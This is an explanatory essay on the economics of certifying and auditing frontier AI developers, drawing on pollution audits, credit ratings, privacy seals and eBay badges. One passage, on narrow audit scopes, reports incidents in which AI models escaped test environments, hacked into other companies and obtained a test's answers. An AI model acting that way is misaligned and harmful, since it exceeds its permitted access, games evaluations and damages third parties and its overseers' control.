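None of this explains why nonprofits report only pass or fail. They controlled 209 of the 363 eco-label schemes on a 2009 list, and many of them exist to inform consumers. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) therefore studies a certifier that wants only to tell the public as much as possible. The paper concludes that exact grades are never the best choice if applying is voluntary and costs something. A middling firm won't bother to apply for a grade that shows it is mediocre, but it may apply for a pass that puts it in the same group as better firms.

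Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the time and trouble of applying reduce a firm's payoff by 0.4. The public's remaining uncertainty is the average squared gap between a firm's true quality and the public's best estimate of it, which is also the average remaining variance. With no certificates, it is 1/12, or about 0.083.

With exact grades, a firm at the cut-off x gets the same payoff whether it applies (x − 0.4) or not (x/2), so x is 0.8 and only the top fifth apply. A firm at 0.7 would get 0.3 by applying and 0.4 by staying out. The public knows the exact grade of each firm in the top fifth, but only that the rest are below 0.8. The remaining variance is 0.8³/12, or 0.043.

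With a single pass mark at 0.5, certified firms average 0.75 and the others 0.25. The difference of 0.5 more than covers the cost, so every firm in the top half applies, including the one at 0.7. Although the certifier publishes less about each applicant, the public can now place every firm within half the full range, and the remaining variance is 0.5²/12, or 0.021.

An "honors" scheme does better still. It gives a plain pass to firms that score between 0.4 and 0.8 and publishes exact scores above 0.8.

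| What the certifier publishes | Who applies if it is voluntary | Remaining variance, voluntary | Remaining variance, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Exact grades | Top 20% | 0.043 | 0 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact scores from 0.8 | Top 60% | 0.011 | 0.011 |

If the law requires every firm to be assessed, exact grades leave no uncertainty about any of them. The only argument for coarse grades was that they encourage firms to apply, which is unnecessary when firms have no choice. The drawback is that every firm then bears the cost of an assessment.

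Real labels fit the pattern: of the 174 voluntary eco-labels in OECD countries for which Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances gives the energy use and expected cost. Five compulsory labels is a small sample, and governments may prefer detail for other reasons.

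Even in a voluntary scheme, the case for pass/fail depends on a high cost of applying. In the example, exact grades give the public more information than pass/fail whenever applying costs less than about 0.31, nearly a third of the distance between the worst firm and the best. At a cost of 0.1, exact grades leave a variance of 0.0007, compared with 0.021 for pass/fail. The comparison also depends on how quality is distributed. If most firms are good and few are poor, there can be costs at which exact grading attracts no applicants but pass/fail still attracts some. If most are poor, pass/fail can beat even the honours scheme once the cost is high enough.

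The Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill rely on compulsion, so neither needs vague grades to attract developers. The Connecticut pilot and the California framework are voluntary, so the argument has some force there. For companies as large as the accord's signatories, an audit probably costs little compared with what a good grade could be worth. They may worry more about revealing secrets to an auditor. A law can more easily force a developer to submit to an audit than to be forthcoming during it. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model leaves that problem out because its certifier measures every applicant perfectly.

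### Failing in secret and trying again

A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the developer may have failed earlier attempts. Suppose an audit passes 95% of safe developers and 5% of risky ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a developer is safe by 19. If developers can secretly try up to five times, and chance errors are independent across attempts, a risky developer passes 23% of the time and a safe one almost always does. A pass now multiplies the odds by only 4.4, or by 2.5 if ten attempts are allowed. This calculation doesn't apply if a developer makes repairs between attempts, because it is then safer when it passes than when it failed.

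An applicant rejected by one certifier can also apply to a less demanding one. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models a market with a demanding certifier, which passes only high-quality products, and an easier one, which also passes low-quality products but rejects worthless ones. Sellers don't know the quality of their own products.

In a simple example that excludes worthless products, half the products are worth 10 to buyers and half are worth 4. A second application delays the sale, which costs the seller 10% of the price. If every seller went straight to the easy certifier, buyers would pay the average value, 7. But a single seller can do better by trying the demanding certifier first. Half the time it passes and gets 10. Otherwise it hides the rejection, goes to the easy certifier and gets 7 less 10%, or 6.3. This averages 8.15, so every seller does the same. Buyers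 then realise that any seller with the easy certificate has already failed elsewhere, and they pay only 4 for its product. After the loss from delay, sellers average 6.8, less than the 7 they would have received if they had all gone straight to the easy certifier.

Publishing rejections would end this, because a seller that failed the demanding test could no longer be mistaken for an average one. Trying that test first would then bring in 6.8 on average, compared with 7 for going directly to the easy certifier, so all the sellers would choose the easy one and be slightly better off. Buyers would know less, because the two certificates had separated high quality from low and now every seller would hold the same one. A rule that made failed AI audits public could have the same effect if developers were free to choose a more lenient auditor, but not if every auditor had to apply the same standard.

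Certifiers keep rejections quiet partly because applicants prefer it, and partly because a strict certifier with market power gains when buyers suspect that it rejected its more lenient rivals' customers. In Farhi and colleagues' model, this secrecy survives competition between certifiers because sellers choose who certifies them, and it would persist even if buyers paid. American college entrance tests historically reported a student's earlier attempts, probably because colleges had the power to demand it. Bond issuers have had more say over their ratings. An issuer that disliked a proposed rating could appeal, and if the appeal failed, it could pay the agency a "break-up fee" and the rating might never appear.

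Exact grades would also let sellers avoid the stigma of using an easy certifier. In the example, if a certifier published each product's true quality, sellers would get 10 or 4 at the first attempt, an average of 7 with no delay. They would prefer this to the 6.8 they get by trying the demanding certifier first, as long as grading added less than 0.2 to the cost. Sellers that fear a bad grade more than they value a good one would still want a plain pass. AI developers may well be among them if a poor grade could later be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

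Under Connecticut's pilot, a developer that one verification organisation turns down could apply to another. A court weighing the certificate would then want to know how many organisations the developer had tried, and whether it had fixed anything between applications.

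## When developers choose and pay their auditors

A developer doesn't have to fail one audit before it looks for an easier one. Most of the schemes now planned would let it choose and pay its auditor from the start, and the White House accord has no rule on independence. Take again the six developers with yearly risks of 0.5%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 8% and 8%. Their certificates could lose their meaning in five steps:

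1. All six hire a strict auditor, whose bar is 3%. Four pass, and the two at 8% fail.
2. Those two move to a rival auditor with a bar at 10%, and pass.
3. The strict auditor has lost a third of its income, and its other clients notice that a pass is easier to get elsewhere.
4. To keep them, it moves its own bar to 10%.
5. All six developers now hold a certificate.

After the first step, a hospital could expect a certificate holder to have a risk of 1.25%. By the last step, the expected risk is 3.5%, the same as without audits.

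This happens only if certificates from the two auditors are worth about the same. If hospitals knew the rival's bar, its certificate would be worth little to a developer at 8%. But customers may not know each auditor's bar, and a law can give certificates from different auditors the same value. Under Connecticut's pilot, for example, a certificate from any approved organisation would help its holder in court.

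Fear for its reputation might keep an auditor strict, but that fear is weaker in a small market. Suppose an auditor that fails a developer has an even chance of losing it as a client, an average loss of half a client. If the auditor passes the developer instead, there is an 8% chance of a serious incident within the year, after which all its clients leave. An auditor with 100 clients would then lose eight on average by being lenient, far more than by being strict. An auditor with all six frontier developers as clients would lose about half a client either way. One with two clients would lose only 0.16 of a client by being lenient, so it has an incentive to pass the developer.

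Even without a lenient auditor, a developer can get an undeserved pass by trying honest auditors until one passes it, or by agreeing on a scope that leaves out its main risk.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest evidence on leniency comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire a certified auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

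In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

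Near the end, the colleges back-checked plants under the old system without telling the auditors beforehand. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as emitting between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit and 19% in that range just below it. Auditors were making up readings that looked good enough to avoid attention. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster just below the limit.

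Under the old system, auditors falsely passed 29% of readings across all pollutants. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors reported as passes | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a reported pass | 1.5 | 7 |

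The last two rows are calculated on the assumption that auditors never reported a genuine pass as a violation. If so, a pass under the old system was only weak evidence that a plant was within the limit, and after the reform it was much stronger evidence. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their pass rate was 18 percentage points lower under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

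Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

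Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers could also have a second team measure the same chimney and compare the readings, an advantage that AI auditors lack.

Credit ratings show a similar bias. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

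### Shopping among honest auditors

Certificates can be inflated even if every auditor is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models bond issuers that collect ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favourable. Each agency's rating is right on average but imprecise, and investors take the published one at face value.

Suppose passing an audit requires a score of 70 and a developer deserves 65. If auditors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer has a 31% chance of passing with one auditor and an 84% chance of passing with at least one of five. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the chance with five auditors is just 3%. Shopping for an auditor therefore helps only when auditors disagree, which in Skreta and Veldkamp's model happens when what they rate is complex. They conclude that more competition among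 rating agencies would worsen the bias that shopping creates.

Frontier AI is complex in this sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that evaluators use different threat models and scoring rules, and that what counts as a pass is often not written down. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models rating agencies that can knowingly inflate a rating to win the issuer's fee, at some risk to their reputation. Two competing agencies can then serve investors worse than a single one, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can buy one from the other agency. Inflation is most likely in booms, when more investors trust ratings and failures are rarer. Serious AI incidents may also be rare enough for a lenient auditor to go undetected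 for years.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge in advance. An issuer could still hide the ratings it disliked, though.

### A scope that leaves out the main risk

A narrow audit can pass a developer whose total risk is over the limit, even if the auditor is honest and the developer has no other auditor to choose. Suppose a developer's risk is 8%, with 2 percentage points from its released products and 6 from models that it tests and uses internally. If the limit is 3%, an auditor that examines only the products correctly measures 2% and passes the developer.

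An audit of released products alone wouldn't have covered the test environments involved in the incidents that companies disclosed in summer 2026. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three companies months earlier without anyone noticing, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet.

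Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, outside assessments concentrated on what models could do, especially in relation to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and on whether the models deceived people. Assessors seldom saw a company's internal processes or the AI systems it used in-house, and the researchers knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Assessors rarely had more than a few weeks and sometimes had only days. Developers negotiated the scope of the assessments in confidential contracts.

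### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A lax certificate can also attract the worst applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, Edelman (2011) studied TRUSTe, which issued the best-known privacy seal for websites. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam, unwanted software and other hazards. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites (about 5.4% compared with 2.5%).

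Edelman argues that this happened because TRUSTe did little to verify whether applicants deserved trust. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because visitors already trust it, while a dubious site has more to gain. A strict certifier would turn the dubious site away. He found that sites with a competing seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more likely to be trustworthy. His measure of trustworthiness doesn't perfectly match what TRUSTe certified, since a site could keep its privacy promises and still offer harmful downloads. But TRUSTe's checks were weak even by its own standards. The US Federal Trade Commission later charged that it had skipped the promised yearly review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

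This kind of selection ends once every developer has the certificate. Suppose that at first only the two developers with an 8% risk get a certificate from a lax auditor. Certificate holders then have an average risk of 8% and the other four developers average 1.25%, so a hospital should avoid the holders. When the other four also get the certificate, the holders' average falls to 3.5%, and having a certificate no longer indicates higher risk. The auditor is still as lax as before, though, and might also pass a newcomer with a 20% risk.

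The accord's signatories have all agreed to hire auditors by the same date, so having an auditor won't show which companies are riskier. Their choice of auditor still could, if the riskiest companies look for the most lenient auditors.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Defenders of independent verification organisations expect competition to make the organisations stricter. In *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, the nonprofit Fathom predicts "a race to the top" as verifiers compete to provide assurance. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue that outsiders currently have no independent way to tell developers with excellent safety practices from mediocre ones. They want the FRONTIER Act to create a market for verification, which would build expertise outside the developers and give insurers a basis for judging risk.

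*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that submit to a private body's oversight would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise and supervise several such bodies, which would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. The plan includes safeguards against the bodies competing by lowering their standards. Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom, which says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers.

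LawAI objects that verifiers that depend on developers for income have a financial reason to go easy on them, and it would require liability insurance instead. Freedman and Hadfield point out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies do hire their auditors, and in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor.

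Whether competition among verifiers raises standards depends on why developers want the certificate. It can if customers will pay more for a product that a demanding verifier has approved. If developers mainly want protection in court, and every licensed verifier can provide it, the most lenient verifier has the advantage unless the government prevents this. A licence alone is not enough. In Gujarat, every auditor had one, but the regulator thought their reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review. Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that the regulator wasn't using its powers, and that auditors reported much more honestly once someone checked their work. The case for competing verifiers therefore depends on how well their work is checked.

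CIO Dive reports that California's AB 1405 will set independence standards for the auditors on its register. Such standards can keep out auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on the register.

### Remedies in a market with six clients

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They don't recommend a particular payment model, because there is little evidence on which works best. The last column of the table describes how each remedy might work with six developers and, say, three auditors.

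| Remedy | Intended effect | With six clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fund run by a regulator | No developer pays its own auditor | Easy to collect from six companies |
| Industry-wide levy | The same | The six would dominate an industry body, so an independent one should run it |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the audit misses a risk | Insurers would compete for the same six clients |
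| Payment by business customers | The payer wants an accurate answer | There are many customers, but each can leave the cost to others |
| Disclosure of financial ties | Readers can allow for bias | Most auditors would disclose that they rely on one or two developers |
| Standard contract terms | Less shopping and fewer narrow scopes | Only six contracts to change |
| Waiting periods for job moves | Auditors can't hope for a job with a client | Few people are qualified, and this would leave fewer |
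| An official body to audit the auditors | Poor auditors lose the right to work | It could inspect every audit, but banning one auditor would leave two developers without one |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. Two of the paper's many authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which also helps fund AVERI, according to Fortune (2026). An insurance business could gain if it became normal for insurers to pay auditors. Ball and people from Fathom and LawAI are also authors, so the paper is not the work of one side in the licensing dispute.

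A fund run by a regulator is the payment model closest to what worked in Gujarat. Random assignment would be harder to copy because few organisations can audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings. With three-year assignments, two developers would change auditors each year on average.

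Back-checks would also need a different design. If an official body rechecked a random fifth of audits, an auditor with two clients would have only a 36% chance of being checked in a given year, compared with 96% for an auditor with 15 clients, the maximum for a Gujarat audit team. But with only six audits in total, the body could recheck them all, which would be impractical in a large market. An accuracy bonus would make less sense, because a ranking of three auditors based on two audits each would depend heavily on luck.

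Waiting periods would make auditors harder to staff because so few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist safety evaluation organizations employ only a few hundred people full-time. METR, one of the best known, has between 21 and 50. Developers are an obvious place to recruit from, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR.

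An evaluator can also depend on a developer without taking its money. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier developers, but evaluators need access to the next model, which the developer can refuse. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, for not addressing this pressure. He adds that the rules' check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Paying auditors centrally wouldn't remove the pressure over access, but a law giving the assigned auditor a right of access could.

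Deeper access can also make evaluators less independent. Amodei's proposal for employee-like access would have outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, with the right to publish what they find. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also directs a consultancy, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but there are only six developers, most of them direct rivals, so evaluators would often arrive knowing a competitor's secrets.

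## How a pass/fail line changes safety effort

In the examples so far, each developer's risk was fixed, and the certificate only revealed something about it. But developers can also make their models safer to get the certificate. How much safer depends on the pass mark and on what the certifier publishes about developers who pass.

Consider again the town inspector's sticker, which requires a score of 70. A kitchen that would score 62 has a good reason to improve by eight points, but if a kitchen at 71 raised its score to 98, diners would still see the same sticker. If cleaning costs money and diners see only stickers, some kitchens will improve and others will let their standards slip until they cluster at or just above 70, which economists call bunching. The town's food gets safer overall only if the improvements outweigh the declines.

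### Three developers and one bar

Suppose three developers differ in how cheaply they can make their models safer. Call this their ability, a, and let it be 0.6 for the weakest, 1.0 for the middle one and 1.4 for the strongest. Each chooses a safety level q, where zero means no effort, at a cost of

q² / 2a

so early improvements are cheap and later ones expensive. Reaching a level of 1 costs the weakest developer 0.83 and the strongest 0.36. Customers pay each developer an amount equal to the safety they infer from whatever the certifier publishes, and a developer that fails earns 0. This is a small version of the model that Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, uses for schools, employers and product certifiers.

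If the certifier publishes exact safety levels, the marginal return on safety is 1 and the marginal cost is q/a. Each developer therefore chooses q = a, and the mean safety level is 1.0.

Now suppose that the certifier publishes only a pass or a fail, with the bar at B. Nobody goes beyond B, because customers couldn't see it. Customers know this, so they pay exactly B for a certified product. A developer then compares B, minus the cost of reaching it, with 0, and it goes for the pass as long as

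B − B² / 2a ≥ 0

which means any bar up to 2a. Each developer will go up to twice as far as it would if its score were public, because a small shortfall now costs it everything. With public scores, the middle developer would gain slightly by slipping from 1.2 to 1.0, since it would save 0.22 in costs and lose 0.20 in income. With a bar at 1.2, the same slip would lose it the whole 1.2.

| What the certifier publishes | Weakest | Middle | Strongest | Mean safety | Passes |
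|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact levels | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.00 | – |
| Pass/fail, bar at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 3 of 3 |
| Pass/fail, bar at 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 3 of 3 |
| Pass/fail, bar at 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 2 of 3 |
| Pass/fail, bar at 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 2 of 3 |
| Minimum of 1.2, exact levels above it | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.27 | 3 of 3 |

(A developer that would just break even is assumed to go for the pass.)

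All three developers pass at any bar up to 1.2, including one so low that passing takes almost no work. They are twice as safe with the bar at 1.2 as with it at 0.6. When everyone passes, effort depends only on the height of the bar, so an outsider who knows the pass rate but not the bar learns nothing about effort.

With the bar at 1.6, the weakest developer gives up and the mean falls to 1.07. A bar that one developer fails can still raise the mean. At 2.0, the weakest developer still does nothing, but the mean is 1.33, the highest that any single bar can achieve here. Whether this is better than having all three developers at 1.2 depends on the danger. If one careless developer could cause a disaster by itself, the mean is a poor guide, and most people would prefer all three at 1.2, unless the law also kept any developer that failed off the market.

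In the last row of the table, the certifier fails every developer below 1.2 and publishes the exact level of every developer above it, which economists call lower censorship. The weaker two developers behave as they did with the plain pass, but the strongest now raises its level to 1.4, since customers can see the difference and will pay for it.

Developers would prefer a certificate that shows exact safety levels to one that shows only a pass at 1.2. After costs, exact levels leave them with 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, while the pass leaves them with 0, 0.48 and 0.69, so the extra safety makes all three worse off. Xiao finds more generally that full disclosure is best if the certifier cares about developers' costs as much as they do. The case for a demanding minimum depends on the certifier valuing safety more than developers and their customers do. A regulator has good reason to, because an AI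 accident could hurt people who aren't customers, but it is harder to see why an auditor chosen and paid by developers would value safety more than they do.

When six developers' risks were fixed, their identical certificates hid the fact that some were 16 times as risky as others. In this example, customers can tell exactly how safe each of the three certified developers is, because the certificate has led them all to settle at a known bar. But the certificate can only remove differences in the kind of safety that the auditor measures, and a developer under pressure to reach the bar might take the money from another kind.

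### When a plain pass is best

Xiao solves the problem for a continuous range of abilities, assuming that the certifier wants the highest average and always gives the same performance the same rating. The answer depends on where most developers are in the range.

Suppose a certifier that publishes exact levels starts reporting every level from 0.9 to just below 1.1 as 0.9. Developers with abilities between 0.9 and 1.0 drop to 0.9, because going a little higher no longer shows. Those between 1.0 and 1.1 climb to 1.1 to set themselves apart. The average drop and the average climb are both 0.05, so the change raises average safety only if more developers are in the upper half. Average safety is therefore higher if the certifier combines levels where the number of developers rises with ability and publishes exact levels where it falls.

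| How abilities are distributed | Best scheme for average safety | The weakest developers |
|---|---|---|
| More developers at each higher level | Pass/fail with a high bar | Some may give up |
| Most developers near one level in the middle | Minimum with scores above it | Some may give up |
| Fewer developers at each higher level | Minimum that everyone meets, with scores above it | All pass |

In the first row, Xiao's best bar is high enough that even the most capable developer has to do more than it would if the rating showed exact levels. If developers fall into two separate clusters of ability, the best scheme can be a high pass, a low pass and a fail. If a few developers are far more capable than the rest, a partly random rating can do better still, though a regulator might find it hard to defend. Such a rating sometimes gives a weaker developer the same score as a stronger one, which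 makes the weaker one's effort more worthwhile.

Differences in ability between developers also matter. In a 2020 paper, Andriy Zapechelnyuk studies a regulator that certifies products to benefit consumers, which under his assumptions is equivalent to maximising average quality. According to Xiao's summary, a plain pass is best in his model only if differences in ability are small. With the costs in the example, "small" means that the strongest developer is at most twice as able as the weakest. The strongest of the three is 2.3 times as able as the weakest, which is why publishing scores above 1.2 made a difference. If its ability had been 1.1, it would have stopped at 1.2 whether or not higher scores were published.

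These results describe averages, which can hide large differences between developers. Suppose abilities run evenly from 0 to 1. With exact levels, safety also runs evenly from 0 to 1, and the mean is 0.5. With a pass/fail bar at 1, half the developers go to 1 and half do nothing, so the mean is again 0.5. The two schemes are equally good by Xiao's measure, but a regulator worried about the worst developer would disagree, because the bar leaves half the industry making no effort. The results also assume that every developer faces the same test, so they don't take into account the argument that a vague grade attracts more applicants.

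*Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* models a market with a profit-seeking monopoly certifier. The market is more efficient than it would be with no certifier, but sellers still produce lower quality than they would if buyers could see everything.

### Rank, and effort that only shows

Developers may care about beating their rivals as well as what customers pay. Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos showed in 2010, according to Xiao, that coarse grades are the best way to motivate students who care about rank if their abilities are far apart. Suppose one student scores 80 without working and 90 with work, while another scores 60 without working and 70 with work. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the abler student comes first whatever either does, so neither has a reason to work. If the teacher reports only who scored above 85, the abler student has to work to come first.

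When all six developers hold the certificate, it gives none of them a higher rank. Developers who care about status might still work to keep it, because any one that lost it would rank below the other five. That would motivate them to meet the standard but not to exceed it.

A developer could spend heavily on documents and demonstrations for the auditor without making its models any safer. *Labels* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies this case, in which quality is fixed and the spending only serves to prove it. Publishing every quality level exactly is then wasteful, because each published distinction gives developers another reason to spend. The lowest distinctions are particularly expensive, since every developer above them has to spend enough to deter those below from imitating it. Giving a small group at the bottom a single grade reduces what everyone above has to spend, though they must still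 spend enough to set themselves apart from that group. Customers lose very little, because the developers in the group are nearly alike.

Whitmeyer finds that under further conditions, including diminishing returns to a better reputation, the best scheme overall is a single group at the bottom and exact certification above it. This is the same design, a minimum with scores above it, that did well in the three-developer example. In that example it got weaker developers to do more useful work, but its advantage here is that it spares everyone some useless work. A regulator choosing a bar for AI developers would want to know whether the effort it encouraged was useful, and may not be able to tell from the auditor's scores alone.

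### If customers don't pay for safety

The assumption that matters most for AI is that customers pay more for products they infer to be safer. Xiao makes this assumption explicitly, and the whole three-developer example depends on it. If customers pay only half as much for each unit of safety, each developer's limit falls by half, to 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. All three used to meet the bar at 1.2, but now only the strongest finds it worth meeting, and mean safety falls from 1.2 to 0.4. If customers pay a quarter as much, nobody meets the bar. Reporting exact safety levels doesn't solve the problem either, since at half the reward it produces a mean of only 0.5.

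Buyers pay slightly more for some certified sellers. *Designing Quality Certificates* puts the price premium for eBay's Top Rated Seller badge at 1.5% before a 2016 redesign and 1.8% after it. That was apparently enough to get some sellers to change how they worked, although shipping a parcel on time costs far less than making a frontier model safer. A hospital might pay more for an AI supplier it believed to be safer, because the hospital would suffer if the system failed, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a cyberattack on someone else.

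The reward also depends on what customers think of a developer without a certificate. In the example, a developer that fails earns 0, so a certificate is worth having even if everyone holds one. On eBay, where sellers without a badge could still be good, Elfenbein and colleagues found that the badge was worth less where more sellers had it. If customers would happily buy from an uncertified developer, a developer would lose little by going without a certificate that all the others hold.

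A law can reward developers for passing when customers don't, for example with help in court or permission to sell. In the example, a fixed reward of 1.2 would get the weakest developer to accept any bar up to 1.2. Doubling the bar to 2.4 would quadruple the required reward to 4.8, because costs rise with the square of safety. A fixed reward is also the same whether the bar is 0.6 or 1.2, so it gives developers no reason to avoid a lenient certifier.

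### eBay's stricter badge

In September 2009, eBay replaced its Powerseller badge with Top Rated Seller, which was harder to get. Sellers now had to keep buyers' low ratings and complaints each below 0.5% of their transactions, or below a very small number. A senior director told researchers that Powersellers had received fee discounts but had little incentive to give great service.

Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar*, explain why an easy badge can have this effect. In their model, some sellers always provide low quality and others always provide high quality. A third type, strategic sellers, provides medium quality by default and high quality if they make a costly effort. Buyers see only whether a seller has the badge, and they pay a price equal to the average quality of sellers in that group.

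Suppose low, medium and high quality are worth 1, 2 and 3, and there are equal numbers of each type of seller. If medium quality is enough for the badge, badged sellers get 2.5 and the others get 1. A strategic seller that raised its quality to high would still get 2.5, so none of them makes the effort. If the badge requires high quality, badged sellers get 3. If half the strategic sellers then make the effort, the sellers without a badge are a mixture of low and medium quality worth 1.33 on average, so a strategic seller gains 1.67 by earning the badge. Only those whose effort costs less than 1.67 will make it. Average quality across the market rises from 2 to 2.17.

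Strategic sellers make no effort under the easy badge because all of them qualify without any. But a standard that everyone passes can still require effort. In the three-developer example, all three passed at 1.2, and all three had to work for it. To judge a universal certificate, we need to know whether its holders would have met the standard anyway. A company that writes its own standards, as the White House accord allows, has little reason to set them above what it already does.

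Hui and colleagues tested the model on eBay's internal records from October 2008 to September 2010. The figures here are from the draft version, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), *Raising the Bar*. The average share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% in the year before the change to about 4% just after it. The rules were the same across the roughly 400 product categories, but they affected some much more than others. When the researchers applied the new rules to sellers who had held the old badge in the month before the change, the share who would lose it ranged from under 10% in some categories to as much as 50% in others.

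They then compared how quality changed in the harder-hit categories with how it changed in the others, so that anything affecting the whole site would cancel out. The same comparison on data from a year earlier showed no effect, which makes the result more credible. Ordinary feedback was a poor measure of quality because the average seller's was 99.3% positive, so they divided the number of positive ratings by the number of transactions, which counts a buyer's silence against the seller.

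The table shows how much more quality changed, in percentage points, in a category where an extra 10% of badge holders lost the badge.

| Sellers before the change | First 3 months | First 6 months | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the old badge and already met the new rules | No clear change | No clear change | +1.1 |
| Lost the badge and regained it within 3 months | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Lost the badge and didn't regain it in that time | No clear change | No clear change | +0.5 |
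| Had no badge and didn't meet the new rules | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The pattern fits the model fairly well. The sellers who improved soonest were those who had fallen short of the new standard but could reach it. This is partly a result of how the sellers were grouped, because they had to do well to regain the badge and be counted in that row. Grouping everyone who lost the badge avoids this problem, and that group still improved, by 0.4 points over six months and 0.9 in months 7 to 12. The later gain among sellers who already met the new rules is harder to explain, since in the model they have no reason to change.

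The average quality of existing sellers did not clearly change. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2021), in *Online Appendix for "Raising the Bar"*, also found no clear change on three other measures, including buyers' claims. The stricter badge changed the behavior of a fairly small group, and most established sellers carried on as before.

New sellers in the more affected categories averaged 0.6 points better in the first three months and 0.4 points better over the longer periods. The badge had become more valuable to excellent sellers, so more of them entered. Hui and colleagues think much of the improvement came from this change in who was selling rather than from greater effort. Few companies could enter frontier AI, so a stricter certificate would have to work mainly by changing what existing developers do.

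Prices also moved as the model predicts, and the gap between sellers who kept the badge and those who lost it makes the effort worthwhile. Within three months, prices had fallen by about 3% for sellers who lost the badge, relative to sellers who never had one, and had risen by a little under 3% for those who kept it.

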